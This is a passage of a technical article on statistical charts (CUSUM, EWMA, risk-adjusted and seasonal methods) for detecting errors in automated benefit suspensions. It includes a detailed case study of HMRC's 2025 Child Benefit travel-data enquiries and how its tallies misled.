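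Week 3 had as many errors as week 9, but an ordinary week followed and the total went back to zero. In weeks 7 to 9 the error count stayed high, and the total passed 5. A three-sigma chart of the same counts has an upper limit of about 11.5, so it would not have signalled in any of these weeks.

Small examples can make a CUSUM chart look faster than it is. Bourazas gives one in a lecture, where the average of simulated data rises by 0.2 standard deviations after ten samples of five. The ordinary chart never signals, and the CUSUM signals three samples after the change. But the ten samples after the change happened to average about 0.6 instead of 0.2. By the run-length formula in the same lecture, the CUSUM would take about 22 samples on average to detect a true rise of 0.2.

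### How long until a signal

That formula is an approximation by the statistician David Siegmund. It assumes independent, normally distributed data, and it measures h and the distance from the normal average to the reference value in standard deviations. If d is that distance and b = h + 1.166, the average run length when nothing is wrong is

(e<sup>2db</sup> − 2db − 1) / (2d²)

Sandeep and Mukhopadhyay (2024), in *A Multi-objective Economic Statistical Design of CUSUM Chart*, chose it mainly because it is simple. The same expression gives the detection delay when a fault has pushed the average above the reference value, which makes d negative.

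At a 5% error rate, the number of errors in 100 files has a standard deviation of 2.18. The reference value is therefore 2.24/2.18 = 1.03 standard deviations above the average, and h is 5/2.18 = 2.29 standard deviations. The formula gives about 570 weeks between false alarms. At 10%, the standard deviation is 3 and the average is 0.92 standard deviations above the reference value, so the formula gives 2.5 weeks to detection.

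The three-sigma chart's average run lengths are easier to calculate. The chance of 12 or more errors in a week is 1 in 234 at a 5% error rate and 1 in 3.4 at 10%, so the average run lengths are 234 weeks and 3.4 weeks. On these figures, the CUSUM detects the rise to 10% slightly sooner and gives less than half as many false alarms.

The figure of 570 weeks is far too high. Steiner and colleagues describe a more exact method in their appendix. It divides the possible values of the total into small steps, works out the chance of moving from each value to every other in one week, and solves for the average time until a signal. With the true probabilities for error counts, this gives about 236 weeks between false alarms and 2.6 weeks to detection. Nearly all of the discrepancy comes from using the normal curve. A normal curve with the same spread puts the chance of 12 or more errors at about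 1 in 700, which is too low because error counts have a longer upper tail.

So the two charts give false alarms equally often, and the CUSUM saves less than a week. An agency that relied on the rough formula would expect one false alarm every eleven years but get one about every four and a half. The exact calculation takes little extra work because a free function, documented in Quantargo's *arlCusum*, does it for counts and proportions.

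The CUSUM's advantage is greater for smaller rises. The last column of this table is for a chart designed to detect a rise from 5% to 7%, with the reference value rounded to 6 errors and h set at 9. The run lengths come from the exact method.

| Share of suspensions wrong | Three-sigma chart: average weeks to a signal | CUSUM for 10%: average weeks | CUSUM for 7%: average weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
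| 5% (false alarms) | 234 | 236 | 256 |
| 7% | 21 | 12 | 10 |
| 10% | 3.4 | 2.6 | 3.0 |
| 20% | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.1 |

At a 7% error rate, the software wrongly suspends 16 more people a week than usual. This adds up to about 340 extra people before the three-sigma chart signals, and about 150 before the CUSUM designed for such a rise does. At a 20% error rate, the choice of chart makes little difference.

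Because errors are counted in whole numbers, a simple chart can have only certain false-alarm rates. Lowering the three-sigma chart's threshold to 11 errors would produce a false alarm every 87 weeks, and raising it to 13 would produce one every 683 weeks. A CUSUM offers more settings, although Bourazas notes that for discrete data it too can reach only certain run lengths.

### The same fault on two measures

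Siegmund's formula is safer for the agency's overall suspension rate, because weekly totals around 800 follow a normal curve more closely. The fault that adds 40 wrongful suspensions a week raises this rate by two-thirds of a standard deviation. A CUSUM with a reference value of 820 suspensions and an h of about 390, paired with a matching chart for falls, would give a false alarm about once every 370 weeks, as often as the three-sigma chart. It would detect the fault in about 19 weeks, while the three-sigma chart would take 102.

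On the chart of reviewed files, nearly the same fault doubles the error rate, and either kind of chart would detect it within three or four weeks on average. Checking whether decisions are right therefore helps more than any refinement of the chart. It also makes overdispersion less of a problem, because the variance of a 100-file sample would rise by only about 2% if errors in the same week had the tiny correlation assumed earlier for suspensions. However, someone has to review 100 files properly each week.

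Splitting the sample among rules soon removes this advantage. With ten files a week for each of ten rules, a CUSUM on one rule would need about three months to detect a doubling of its error rate, for the same time between false alarms. Butt (2026), in *Bernoulli CUSUM and Bayes-Optimal Detection Ceilings for Trust Fraud*, found an extreme version of this problem in ratings of Bitcoin traders, where the typical trader had only two ratings. Butt calculated that for one kind of fraud, even the best possible detector using each trader's ratings alone could score no more than 0.451 on a scale where 1 is perfect.

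All these run lengths also hold only if each week's result is independent of the last. Bourazas shows that a CUSUM designed to give a false alarm every 200 periods gives one every 38 when the correlation between neighbouring periods is 0.5, and one every 743 when it is −0.5. His remedy, as for simple charts, is to chart forecast errors.

### Weighted averages

The exponentially weighted moving average, or EWMA, also combines evidence from several weeks. Each week's value is

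z<sub>t</sub> = λx<sub>t</sub> + (1 − λ)z<sub>t−1</sub>

where λ is a number between 0 and 1. With λ = 0.2, the latest week has a weight of 20%, the week before 16%, and a week ten weeks ago about 2%. *A New p-Control Chart with Measurement Error Correction* (2022) applies this to the proportion of faulty items in each sample, and starts the average at the normal proportion.

After a few months, the standard deviation of this average settles at √(λ/(2 − λ)) times that of a single week. For the example agency with λ = 0.2, this is 0.73 errors, so the three-sigma upper limit is about 7.2. In the nine invented weeks, the average reaches 7.14 in week 9, just below the limit.

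In the first weeks the average varies less than this, so limits based on its final spread are too wide. Muritala, Brown and colleagues (2026) derive limits that change from week to week for their own version of the chart in *A Nonparametric Adaptive EWMA Control Chart for Binary Monitoring*. They recommend a λ of 0.1 to 0.3 for small and moderate changes, 0.3 to 0.6 for large ones, and 0.2 when the size is unknown. Their simulations start from a normal proportion of 50%, far from the error rate of a working benefits system, so an agency should probably recalculate the limits before using them. Their version also smooths a statistic that includes all the data since monitoring began, so a fault that began in the third year would have to outweigh two years of normal data.

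For small, lasting changes, an ordinary EWMA and a CUSUM usually perform about equally well. The EWMA is easier to explain to a manager because its value is a recent average number of errors, whereas a CUSUM total of 3.52 can't be interpreted without knowing k and h. But the EWMA has no reset, so after several unusually good weeks it sits below the normal level, and a new fault first has to bring it back up.

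### Scoring each case against its own risk

A change in the mix of cases can raise the error rate just as it can raise the suspension rate. Suppose reviewers normally find 15% of suspensions wrong among self-employed people, who account for one suspension in seven, and 3.3% among everyone else. If the self-employed share of suspensions doubles, the overall error rate rises from 5% to 6.7%, and the agency's CUSUM would signal after about four months on average.

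Steiner and colleagues designed their risk-adjusted CUSUM for this situation. Each case has its own expected probability of failure, p, and the chart tests whether the odds of failure (the chance of failure divided by the chance of success) have been multiplied by a given factor, R. *Modeling the patient mix for risk-adjusted CUSUM charts* gives each case a weight of −ln(1 − p + Rp), plus ln R if the case fails. With R = 2, a wrong suspension adds 0.55 to the total if the person is self-employed and 0.66 otherwise, while a correct one subtracts 0.14 or 0.03 respectively. Self-employed cases are harder to get right, so an error in one is weaker evidence of a fault and a correct decision is stronger evidence against one.

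Steiner and colleagues tried this on 6,994 heart operations at one British centre between 1992 and 1998. Of the patients, 461 died within 30 days of surgery. The researchers used the first two years of data to estimate how the risk of death depended on a standard score of each patient's condition before surgery. The estimated risk ranged from 2.5% for the healthiest patients to 86% for the most seriously ill.

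Trainee surgeons had a death rate of 2.5%, and on the unadjusted chart they appeared to be doing better than their colleagues by about March 1995. An experienced surgeon appeared to be doing worse by the end of 1994. Both signals disappeared after adjusting for patients' risk, because trainees operated mostly on low-risk patients and the experienced surgeon on high-risk ones. The example shows that adjustment can change the result substantially. However, nobody was monitoring the centre this way at the time, and the paper reports no separate investigation of the surgeons that could confirm the adjusted result.

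The researchers also compared the likelihood-weighted CUSUM with a simpler CUSUM of observed minus expected deaths. They set both charts to give a false alarm about every 9,600 patients, or nine years. When the odds of death doubled, the likelihood-weighted chart signalled after 215 patients on average and the simpler one after 485.

Risk adjustment makes the chart depend on the risk estimates. Steiner and colleagues warn that some risk factors are open to subjective judgement, so a surgeon could, knowingly or not, rate patients as sicker than they are and appear to perform better than predicted. An agency could likewise appear to perform better by classing more of its files as difficult. It should at least record each file's expected risk before the review, using facts that the reviewer can't alter. As with any adjusted chart, the 15% error rate for self-employed people would count as normal.

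### Which chart for which fault

A three-sigma chart is enough to detect a large, sudden jump, such as the one caused by the two-employer rule. Bourazas points out that this chart is a CUSUM with a reference value three standard deviations above the average and h = 0, which makes it optimal for a jump of six standard deviations. The three-sigma chart also suits faults that last only a week, such as a garbled file, because an ordinary CUSUM's total may start falling before it reaches h.

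The CUSUM is the better choice when the agency can name the smallest lasting rise in error it would not accept. If that size is hard to guess, or if officials want a figure they can read directly, an EWMA is probably easier to use. Risk adjustment is worthwhile when the mix of cases changes often and somebody can estimate each case's risk honestly.

Bourazas notes that organisations often run a three-sigma chart and a CUSUM together. The pair covers both sudden jumps and slow rises, but it gives more false alarms than either chart alone unless the analyst widens the limits. How far to widen them and how high to set h depend on the consequences of false alarms and delays.

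A second CUSUM can look for a fall in the error rate. Steiner and colleagues recommend re-estimating the normal rate if this second chart signals, because a chart set for too high a rate is slow to detect a later rise. Before re-estimating, an agency should check whether its reviewers have become less careful, which would also lower the number of errors they find.

### After the signal

The first week after the CUSUM total was last at zero is a rough estimate of when the fault began. In the nine-week example this is week 7, which is correct, but chance could easily have changed it. At a 10% error rate, about one week in five produces seven errors or fewer. If that had happened in week 7, the total would have stayed at zero and the estimate would have been at least a week late. The estimate can also be too early, because the total is above zero in about one week out of six when nothing is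 wrong.

The same weights show that the start date is quite uncertain. The nine weeks of data are 57% as likely if the rise began in week 8 as if it began in week 7, and 40% as likely if it began in week 6. Each extra week adds 800 suspensions that the agency may have to reopen.

Saha and Ramdas (2025), in *Post-detection inference for sequential changepoint localization*, offer a more careful way to estimate when a change began, which works with any kind of chart. Their method tests whether the data up to the signal are compatible with a change in each possible starting week, and keeps the weeks that pass. The resulting set contains the true starting week with a chosen probability, such as 95%, but only if the signal is not a false alarm. They prove that without this condition, no set of weeks up to the signal can carry such a guarantee for a chart that is bound to give a false alarm eventually,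 as a CUSUM is. An agency could start reopening cases from the earliest week in the set.

The signal does not identify the people affected either. In weeks 7 to 9, reviewers found 27 wrong suspensions in 300 files. At that rate, about 216 of the 2,400 suspensions in those weeks were wrong, but the agency has identified only 27 of the people affected. Reviewers would find about 15 wrong suspensions in three normal weeks, so the 27 include errors from both the new fault and the old ones.

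A signal does not always mean that the average has risen. In one of Bourazas's examples, the average stays the same but the standard deviation doubles, and a CUSUM designed for rises signals after about 15 periods instead of 200. In an agency, a payroll file that was too full one week and too empty the next might cause such a signal.

Steiner and colleagues wanted an independent assessor with clinical knowledge to examine the deaths behind each signal, since the fault might lie with another member of the team or with a risk that the model left out. Similarly, the agency can check whether the 27 wrong files share a rule version, employer file or type of claimant. If most of the extra errors come from one rule, the agency can search all 2,400 suspensions for cases where the software applied it. Once the rule is fixed, the analyst resets the total to zero and restarts the chart. The international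 standard on CUSUM charts, outlined in iTeh's *Control charts*, includes a "fast initial response" version for such restarts. It starts the total part of the way to h instead of at zero, so that the next signal comes sooner if the repair has failed.

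## Appeals and reversals as late and selective evidence

Reviewing 100 files properly every week is expensive, and many agencies don't do it. But claimants already check the decisions made about them, since they know whether they changed jobs or left the country. When they disagree with a decision, they phone, complain or appeal, and sometimes win a reversal, in which the agency, a reviewer or a tribunal undoes the adverse action.

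Reversals are better evidence of error than a count of suspensions, but they come late and only in cases that people contest. Calls arrive within days but are weaker evidence, because a caller may just want help with the form.

### Who contests

Suppose 40 of the example agency's 800 weekly suspensions lead to appeals, and 28 of the appeals succeed. The overturn rate, the share of appeals that succeed, is 70%. If the tribunal always decides correctly, that figure fits both of these situations:

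| | Few errors | Many errors |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong suspensions | 40 of 800 (5%) | 400 of 800 (50%) |
| Wrongly suspended people who appeal | 28 of 40 (70%) | 28 of 400 (7%) |
| Correctly suspended people who appeal | 12 of 760 (1.6%) | 12 of 400 (3%) |
| Overturn rate | 70% | 70% |

The odds that an appeal succeeds equal the odds that a suspension is wrong, multiplied by how much likelier wrongly suspended people are to appeal than correctly suspended ones. Here the odds of success are 70 to 30, or about 2.33. That is 0.053 × 44 if 5% of suspensions are wrong, and 1 × 2.33 if half are. The agency sees only the product, so it can conclude from the appeals only that at least 28 of the 800 suspensions were wrong and at least 12 were right, which puts the error rate between 3.5% and 98.5%. Re-examining a random sample of suspensions would let the agency estimate the error rate within a week.

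Appeals can still show change if people remain as likely to appeal. If a fault doubles the wrong suspensions from 40 to 80, reversals double from 28 to 56, but the overturn rate rises only from 70% to about 83%. With so few appeals, the overturn rate stays within its control limits, while the number of reversals goes far outside its own. Reversals per suspension are therefore a better measure to chart than the overturn rate.

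The number of reversals can rise even when the software is no worse. If a charity starts helping claimants and everyone becomes twice as likely to appeal, reversals double, but the overturn rate (the share of appeals that succeed) stays at 70%, so it is worth plotting as well.

### Counting from the date of the decision

The easiest chart plots reversals by the week they happen. Suppose that 10% of all eventual reversals arrive within four weeks of the suspension, 40% within eight, 80% within 16 and the rest within 26. Eight weeks after the fault begins, weekly reversals have risen from 28 to only about 39, because about 17 of them concern suspensions from before the fault. The upper limit is about 44, and the average weekly count doesn't reach it until week 11 or 12.

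The agency can instead group suspensions by the week it made them and compare each group, or cohort, with earlier ones at the same age. A normal cohort has about 11 reversals after eight weeks, with an upper limit of about 21. The first faulty cohort has 22 on average, so the chance of a signal is slightly better than even. This method detects the fault perhaps three weeks sooner and shows when it began, but by then the fault has wrongly suspended about 320 extra people.

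Comparing cohorts also avoids a misleading reversal rate when volumes change. If the agency suddenly makes 8,000 suspensions a week, this week's reversals still come mostly from the old, smaller cohorts. Dividing them by this week's suspensions gives 0.35% instead of 3.5%, so the system appears to have improved tenfold just as it starts to affect far more people. Plotting reversals by decision date is also misleading if the plot doesn't account for each cohort's age. The newest cohorts then always look best because hardly anyone in them has had time to appeal.

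If the agency wants to estimate the final number of reversals early, it can divide the count so far by the share that normally arrives by that age. For the faulty cohort, 22 reversals at eight weeks imply a final count of 22/0.4 = 55, though chance variation makes anything from about 32 to 78 plausible. At four weeks, the same calculation would be nearly useless. The correction also fails if the pace of reversals changes. A tribunal that clears its backlog will produce more reversals by week eight even if the final number stays the same.

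A cruder method needs no assumption about pace. The agency counts every open case first as right and then as wrong, and the final rate must lie between the two results. The range is usually too wide to be useful early on, but it narrows as cases close.

### Travel records and Child Benefit

HMRC, the UK tax authority, ran into nearly all of these problems in 2025. It pays Child Benefit to about 6.9 million families, who generally have to live in the UK. HMRC could not reliably identify people who had moved abroad without telling it, so it arranged for the Home Office to match claimants against airline records, according to the National Audit Office's *HMRC’s use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026).

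HMRC told the auditors that staff opened each enquiry and suspended each payment manually. By that account, the decisions were not fully automated. But a data match selected the people, and HMRC stopped their payments before hearing from them, so the problem of judging the results is much the same.

The pilot ran from March to December 2024. From a random sample of 200,000 claimants, the Home Office returned 4,262 who appeared to have been away for 12 weeks or longer. Experienced staff checked payroll tax records for signs of continuing work in the UK and removed 527 people, about 12% of the matches. Other checks removed 79 more. HMRC suspended payments to the remaining 3,656 and asked them to prove that they lived in the UK. It eventually found 2,245 of them, or 61%, ineligible.

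Even this baseline changed. In *Child Benefit*, a written answer to Parliament in November 2025, Treasury minister Tomlinson (2025) said that 933 of the 3,656 were eligible, which leaves 74% ineligible. Seven months later the National Audit Office counted 1,411 eligible. The reason for the large rise is unclear, but anyone who had fixed a chart's expected value at 74% would have had to redraw the chart.

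HMRC planned to use experienced staff for the wider rollout in August 2025, but they weren't available in time. It used temporary staff instead, decided the payroll check was too difficult for them, and moved it to the end of the process. Tomlinson answered that the omission was inadvertent. The auditors found that staff had made the change at a workshop in May, without a formal risk assessment.

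Travellers to countries in the European Economic Area now got a 14-page letter with more than 70 questions, instead of the earlier six-page one. The Home Office search now covered absences over the previous five years instead of 12 months, but HMRC noticed this only after the rollout had begun.

By October HMRC had opened 23,794 enquiries and suspended payment in every one. The airline data recorded intentions to travel, so they included people who never left. The Detail's *‘Disastrous’ anti-fraud scheme that wrongly cut child benefits to resume* reported that one family's child had a seizure at the departure gate. Others flew out and returned by ferry, or flew from Belfast and returned through Dublin and across the land border.

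### The first signs

HMRC realised in mid-October that it had a problem, when calls from claimants rose and Members of Parliament and newspapers were raising cases. The National Audit Office found that weekly calls rose from 8% of the number of active enquiries in the week beginning 22 September to 13% a week later. A plain u-chart of this ratio would have signalled the increase.

But the ratio would probably have risen anyway. HMRC had gone from opening fewer than 300 enquiries a week to opening thousands, so many more of its active enquiries were new, and people tend to phone soon after a letter arrives. Dividing calls by the enquiries opened in the preceding two weeks is a rough way to allow for this:

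| Week beginning (2025) | Calls | Calls as a share of active enquiries | Calls as a share of enquiries opened in the two preceding weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 August | 102 | 9% | 14% |
| 1 September | 74 | 5% | 14% |
| 8 September | 141 | 8% | 30% |
| 22 September | 403 | 8% | 24% |
| 29 September | 1,131 | 13% | 29% |
| 13 October | 2,156 | 13% | 28% |

This measure jumped in the week of 8 September, after four weeks at 13% or 14% and five weeks before HMRC saw the problem. It changed little around the start of October. Four weeks is a short baseline, and the September jump may only mean that the earliest letters had reached their one-month deadline. But HMRC had opened only about 2,000 enquiries by the end of the week of the jump, and somebody listening to those 141 calls might have heard about cancelled flights before it sent nearly 22,000 more letters.

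A chart of calls could not have identified the loss of the payroll check as the change, because HMRC had dropped the check before it sent the first letter of the rollout. The quiet weeks in August already included people whom the check would have removed. To compare calls with and without the check, HMRC would have needed the number of calls per letter from the pilot.

Complaints gave no warning. HMRC told the auditors that complaints about Child Benefit claims overall had not increased, but the 23,794 people were about one in 290 of the families receiving the benefit, so a surge among them could easily go unnoticed in that total. HMRC also pointed to low compensation. By April 2026 it had paid £3,200 to 51 people, about one in 280 of those it had by then found eligible. Because people had to show financial loss or distress to get compensation, the number paid is very weak evidence of how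 many the suspensions harmed.

At the end of October HMRC stopped opening new enquiries. It brought back a simpler payroll check and as a result automatically restored 5,327 payments by mid-November. It also let people confirm by phone, without documents, that they lived in the UK, and gave everyone four more weeks to reply. These measures were reasonable for people who had lost their income, but they also changed how fast cases closed and what it took to count as eligible.

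### Tallies that would not stay still

HMRC reported its progress to Parliament in stages. The October and December figures below come from the Treasury Committee's *Work of HM Revenue and Customs* (2026), the record of a hearing on 13 January. The first November figures come from *Child Benefit*, a later written answer by Tomlinson (2025). Beyond the Vote's *Correspondence from HMRC on update on Child Benefit compliance exercise* (2026) summarises HMRC's March letter. The revised and July rows come from a September letter from HMRC's chief executive, Marks (2026).

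| Position | Eligible | Ineligible | Open | Eligible share of closed cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of October 2025, first report | 3,673 | – | – | – |
| End of October, revised | 2,500 | 600 | 20,800 | 81% |
| End of November, first report | 14,994 | 1,019 | 7,781 | 94% |
| End of November, revised | 10,800 | 1,000 | 12,000 | 92% |
| End of December, reported in January | 17,048 | 1,109 | 5,637 | 94% |
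| End of December, revised | 12,800 | 1,000 | 10,000 | 92% |
| End of January 2026, revised | 13,100 | 5,000 | 5,700 | 73% |
| Reported in March | 13,700 | 9,600 | 500 | 59% |
| 27 July | 14,400 | 9,300 | 100 | 61% |

In the pilot, 39% of people turned out to be eligible. November's 94% would be far outside the limits of a p-chart with 39% as its expected value, and an official could easily have concluded that the travel data were almost worthless. By the January hearing, 5% of cases had been confirmed as ineligible, and the committee's chair took this to mean that 5% of the claims were "basically, fraudulent". Marks correctly replied that the share was more likely to settle between 30% and 50%.

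The early figures were lopsided because HMRC closes eligible cases faster than ineligible ones. It can find someone eligible within days if payroll records show they have a job or if they phone. To find someone ineligible, it usually has to wait for a reply that may never come. By the end of November, on the revised figures, HMRC had closed about 75% of the cases that eventually proved eligible and only about 11% of those that proved ineligible.

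Suppose the rollout had been as accurate as the pilot, with 39% of cases eligible and 61% ineligible, and cases had closed at those same speeds. By the end of November, HMRC would have closed 29% of all cases as eligible and 7% as ineligible. About 81% of closed cases would have been eligible, and the chart would have signalled even though accuracy had not changed.

The actual figure of 92% was higher still, so there was also a real difference. To see this in November, HMRC would have needed to know the share of eligible cases among the pilot's closed cases at the same age. Even that comparison would have been unfair after HMRC began accepting phone calls and restoring payments automatically, because both changes made eligible cases close sooner. Tomlinson similarly said in the second answer that the faster process left the rollout's data "not comparable with the pilot."

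Correcting the early tally for open cases would also have been risky. Dividing the 1,000 ineligible cases by a completed share of 11% gives an eventual total of about 9,100. If the analyst had put that share at 8%, the estimate would have been 12,500.

Counting the open cases first as all eligible and then as all ineligible works better here. On the revised November figures, between 1,000 and 13,000 of the 23,800 people would prove ineligible, or 4% to 55%. The rollout could therefore no longer match the pilot's 61%, however the open cases were decided. An accurate tally would have supported an alarm by the end of November, without any assumption about how fast cases close.

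### The recording errors

The figures HMRC published in November implied that at most 8,800 people could be ineligible, but by March it had found 9,600. The maximum was too low because some of the cases HMRC had listed as settled were still unsettled.

According to Beyond the Vote's summary, HMRC had wrongly included cases that went through its initial risk checks but never became enquiries. The revision left the overall total at about 23,800 and moved about 4,200 of November's cases from eligible to open. HMRC also raised its count of enquiries in Northern Ireland from 346 to about 800. Wrongly including cases doesn't obviously explain why the Northern Ireland count was too low, so the published explanation is probably incomplete.

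The old figures were still in use after the correction. The Public Accounts Committee's web page for its parliamentary inquiry, *HMRC’s anti-fraud intervention on child benefit* (2026), invited evidence until July and still included HMRC's report that it had restored payments in over 70% of cases. An agency that charts outcomes should keep each version of the data and mark revisions on the chart, because otherwise a correction this large looks like a sudden change in the claimants.

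### What "ineligible" means

HMRC ended payments to people who did not reply, so "ineligible" includes them. Nobody seems to have published how many there were, but the timing suggests that they were most of the ineligible group. At the January hearing, Marks said the people in the open cases had not responded to "phone calls, letters or anything" and were "deemed to have left the country". HMRC closed about 9,500 cases in January and February, about 8,600 of them as ineligible.

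Failure to reply is some evidence that a person has moved abroad, but people also fail to reply because they are ill or have given up on a 14-page form. HMRC's approach depended on people coming forward. The Detail's *HMRC child benefit crackdown under investigation after thousands of families wrongly targeted* quotes an internal document saying that suspension would have the effect of "prompting customers to contact us to confirm their eligibility". Anyone who did not make contact after losing the payment was counted with people who had emigrated.

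Some people counted as ineligible were later found eligible. Marks reported that reconsiderations, the first stage of challenging a decision, had changed about 300 outcomes by the end of April, and the ineligible total fell from 9,600 in March to 9,300 in July. The "eligible" column may include people who did not qualify, because HMRC accepted some on the strength of a phone call. It is hard to say which error is larger without re-examining a sample from each column.

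The number of people whose payments were wrongly suspended also depends on who is counted. The National Audit Office's press release says that "over 8000" eligible claimants lost payments without warning, although HMRC had found 13,700 eligible by March. The full report gives 8,829 people confirmed as eligible and another 5,327 whom the late payroll check removed. The press release appears to count only the 8,829. HMRC had suspended payments to both groups, which total 14,156 people, or 59% of the enquiries. This total is higher than 13,700 mostly because more people had proved their eligibility by April.

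The split may be rough. Tomlinson (2026) told Parliament in January that HMRC could not completely separate the people cleared by payroll records from those who had sent evidence (*Child Benefit*).

### Could the missing payroll check explain the fall?

Between the pilot and the rollout, the share of enquiries that ended as ineligible fell from 61% to about 40%. The rollout's lack of a payroll check, which public accounts mostly blame, would explain only about eight points of that fall. If HMRC had not run the check in the pilot, the 527 people it removed would have received letters. Counting all of them as eligible gives 2,245 ineligible out of 4,183, or 54%. For its absence alone to lower the rate to 40%, the check would have had to remove about 35% of the matches in the pilot.

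The rollout's figures allow the same test in reverse. The late check removed 5,327 people, or 22%. Excluding these people and the cases still open in April, 9,010 of 17,839 people were ineligible, or about 51%, which is still well below 61%. The missing check seems to account for between a third and a half of the fall. The higher figure depends on a simplified check that, according to HMRC, tended to favour the claimant.

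HMRC thinks the rest of the difference came from letting people confirm their eligibility by phone. This is plausible, and would mean that part of the fall reflects a lower standard of proof rather than worse targeting. The five-year search may also have contributed, because someone who spent four months abroad in 2021 has had plenty of time to return. The published totals can't separate the two effects. Chance is not a serious explanation, since the margin of error on the pilot's 61% is less than two points either way.

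Much of the criticism concerned Northern Ireland, where 744 of the 826 people who received enquiries (90%) were eligible. Excluding them raises the overall ineligible share by only about one percentage point. Still, this was by far the worst result HMRC published for any group, and the pilot might have revealed it.

Jonathan Athow, a senior HMRC official, told the Treasury Committee that the pilot had probably looked at only 140 Northern Ireland cases, which may have been too few for the problem to become apparent. If those cases had matched the pilot's average, about 54 would have been eligible, with three-standard-error limits of about 37 and 71. If 60% had been eligible, the count would have been 84, far above the upper limit. So 140 cases were enough to reveal a large problem, if someone counted them separately from the rest.

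HMRC restarted in March 2026, with the payroll check again done first and a month's notice before any suspension. Marks reported that by 27 July almost half of the 650 or so closed cases were ineligible, "compared to the 39% ineligibility rate seen for the first roll out". But the 39% was measured when almost all cases in the first cohort had closed, while about 3,450 of the 4,100 new enquiries were still open. If eligible people again reply first, the new rate will end up well above half.

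## Baselines that drift

HMRC's pilot result of 61% was a poor baseline for its 2025 rollout because the checks, the staff and the letter had all changed. Most baselines go out of date more slowly. Anyone using a chart built on last year's data assumes that this year's claimants, laws and files are much the same, which seldom stays true for long in a benefits agency.

If officials never update the baseline, the chart will eventually signal every week and they will stop looking at it. But if they update it constantly, the baseline can rise as the system gets worse, so that the chart never signals.

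### What moves a rate when nothing is wrong

These are the usual causes, with examples for the agency that reviews 20,000 cases a week and suspends 4% of them.

| What changes | Example | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Season | Christmas jobs lead to more suspensions in January | A separate expected value for each time of year |
| Economy | More people take casual work | An expected value that depends on the number of people starting jobs |
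| Mix of claimants | The self-employed share doubles | An expected value adjusted for case mix |
| Law | Parliament lowers the earnings limit | Rebasing, planned for the date of the change |
| Source data | Employers report pay weekly instead of monthly | Running the old and new files side by side, then rebasing |
| Software | A new version rounds earnings differently | Running old cases through the new version |

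To adjust for case mix, the agency multiplies each group's usual suspension rate by the number of reviews in that group this week, and adds up the results. With the earlier rates of 10% for the self-employed and 3% for everyone else, the expected total is 286 + 514 = 800. If the self-employed share doubles from one in seven, the expected total rises to 571 + 429 = 1,000. The agency then charts actual suspensions minus expected ones, so the new mix leaves the chart at zero, and a fault that adds 200 suspensions still appears as 200. To adjust for the economy, the analyst can estimate from past data how many suspensions usually come with each extra thousand people starting jobs.

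This works only if the fault can't change which group people are recorded in. Suppose a new release starts recording employees as self-employed and then suspends them at the self-employed rate. The expected total rises along with the wrongful suspensions, so the difference stays near zero.

Before a new law or software release takes effect, an agency can run last month's cases through the new rules, whereas a hospital can't treat last month's patients again. Suppose that, of the same 20,000 people, the old version suspended 800 in a given week and the new version would suspend 860. On the chart, 60 extra suspensions a week is a rise of one standard deviation, which the three-sigma rule would take about 44 weeks to detect on average. The rerun reveals the rise before anyone loses a payment and lists the people whose result changed, so staff can read their files. If the law now requires those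 suspensions, the expected value becomes 860 from the release date. If it doesn't, the release has a fault and the baseline should stay where it is. A rerun can't predict how people will respond to a new law, for instance by working fewer hours, so the first live weeks may still differ from it.

Agencies often move to new software one region at a time. Factories have a similar problem when engineers upgrade one production unit but can't upgrade another. According to iSixSigma, a trade website on quality methods, putting both units on one chart gives improper limits, so each unit needs its own. An agency would similarly need a separate chart for each software version until the last region has moved.

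### Seasons and the Farrington algorithm

Suppose the suspension rate averages 4% over the year but rises to 4.8% every January because of Christmas jobs. With the fixed upper limit of 4.9%, more than a third of January weeks would give a false alarm.

The agency could compare each week with the same time in earlier years. Allévius and Höhle (2017), in *Prospective Detection of Outbreaks*, give the example of judging week 45 against weeks 43 to 47 of previous years. The Farrington algorithm, which public health statisticians in England used for more than twenty years to look for outbreaks of infectious disease, develops this idea. Enki, Garthwaite and colleagues, in *Comparison of Statistical Algorithms for the Detection of Infectious Disease Outbreaks*, set out how it works:

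1. It takes weekly counts from the past five years, using only the seven weeks of each year centred on the current one. That gives 35 baseline weeks.
2. It fits a line to the logarithm of the expected count, log μ = α + βt, where t is time. It assumes that the variance of the count is φμ. For the example agency, a standard deviation of 60 around an average of 800 gives φ = 3,600/800 = 4.5, where pure chance would give about 1.
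3. It reduces the weight of past weeks with unusually high counts, so that old outbreaks do not raise the expected value, and fits the line again.
4. It predicts this week's count and sets an upper limit. In the simplest version the limit is μ₀ + z√(φμ₀ + V), where μ₀ is the prediction, V is the variance of the prediction itself, and z sets the false-alarm rate.
5. It divides the excess over the prediction by the distance from the prediction to the limit. Scores of 1 or more go to epidemiologists, highest first.

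The V term makes the limit wider when the baseline is short, which ordinary control limits don't do.

The original algorithm still gave too many false alarms. Noufaily, Enki and colleagues (2012), in *An Improved Algorithm for Outbreak Detection in Multiple Surveillance Systems*, blamed this on using too few baseline weeks and on reducing the weight of high weeks too drastically. The algorithm reduced the weight of any week more than about one standard deviation above its expected value. Roughly one ordinary week in six is that high, so it discounted normal variation and set the limit too low. The revised algorithm reduces the weight only of weeks more than 2.58 standard deviations above the expected value, which happens by chance about once in 200 weeks. It also uses data from the whole year, with a separate level for each of ten seasonal periods.

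Enki and colleagues tested both on weekly counts for 2,304 diseases. The start of a real outbreak is hard to pinpoint, so they split each series into a baseline and its outbreaks, moved the outbreaks forward twelve months, and recombined them. False positives fell from 1.63% with the original algorithm to 0.76% and 0.87% with two revised versions. Their measure of detection fell only slightly, from 70.7% to about 67%.

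This is good evidence about diseases, but some of it will not apply to benefits. An outbreak usually ends and the count returns to normal, whereas a faulty rule keeps running until somebody changes it, so the bad weeks may outnumber the good ones. Few agencies will have five years of data under the same law. An agency with only two years could give January its own expected value, but that value would be based on just two Januaries.

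### When the baseline follows the fault

Suppose the example agency's suspension rate starts at 4% and rises by 0.1 percentage points a month because a few more employers send garbled records each month. The agency compares each week's rate with the average of the previous 13 weeks, and signals if the difference exceeds 0.9 points.

The rate rises by about 0.023 points a week, and the 13-week average is centred seven weeks back. The current rate therefore stays about 0.16 points above the average, however long the rise continues.

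| Months since the rise began | Suspension rate | Average of previous 13 weeks | Moving upper limit | Fixed upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 4.6% | 4.44% | 5.34% | 4.9% |
| 9 | 4.9% | 4.74% | 5.64% | 4.9% |
| 12 | 5.2% | 5.04% | 5.94% | 4.9% |
| 24 | 6.4% | 6.24% | 7.14% | 4.9% |

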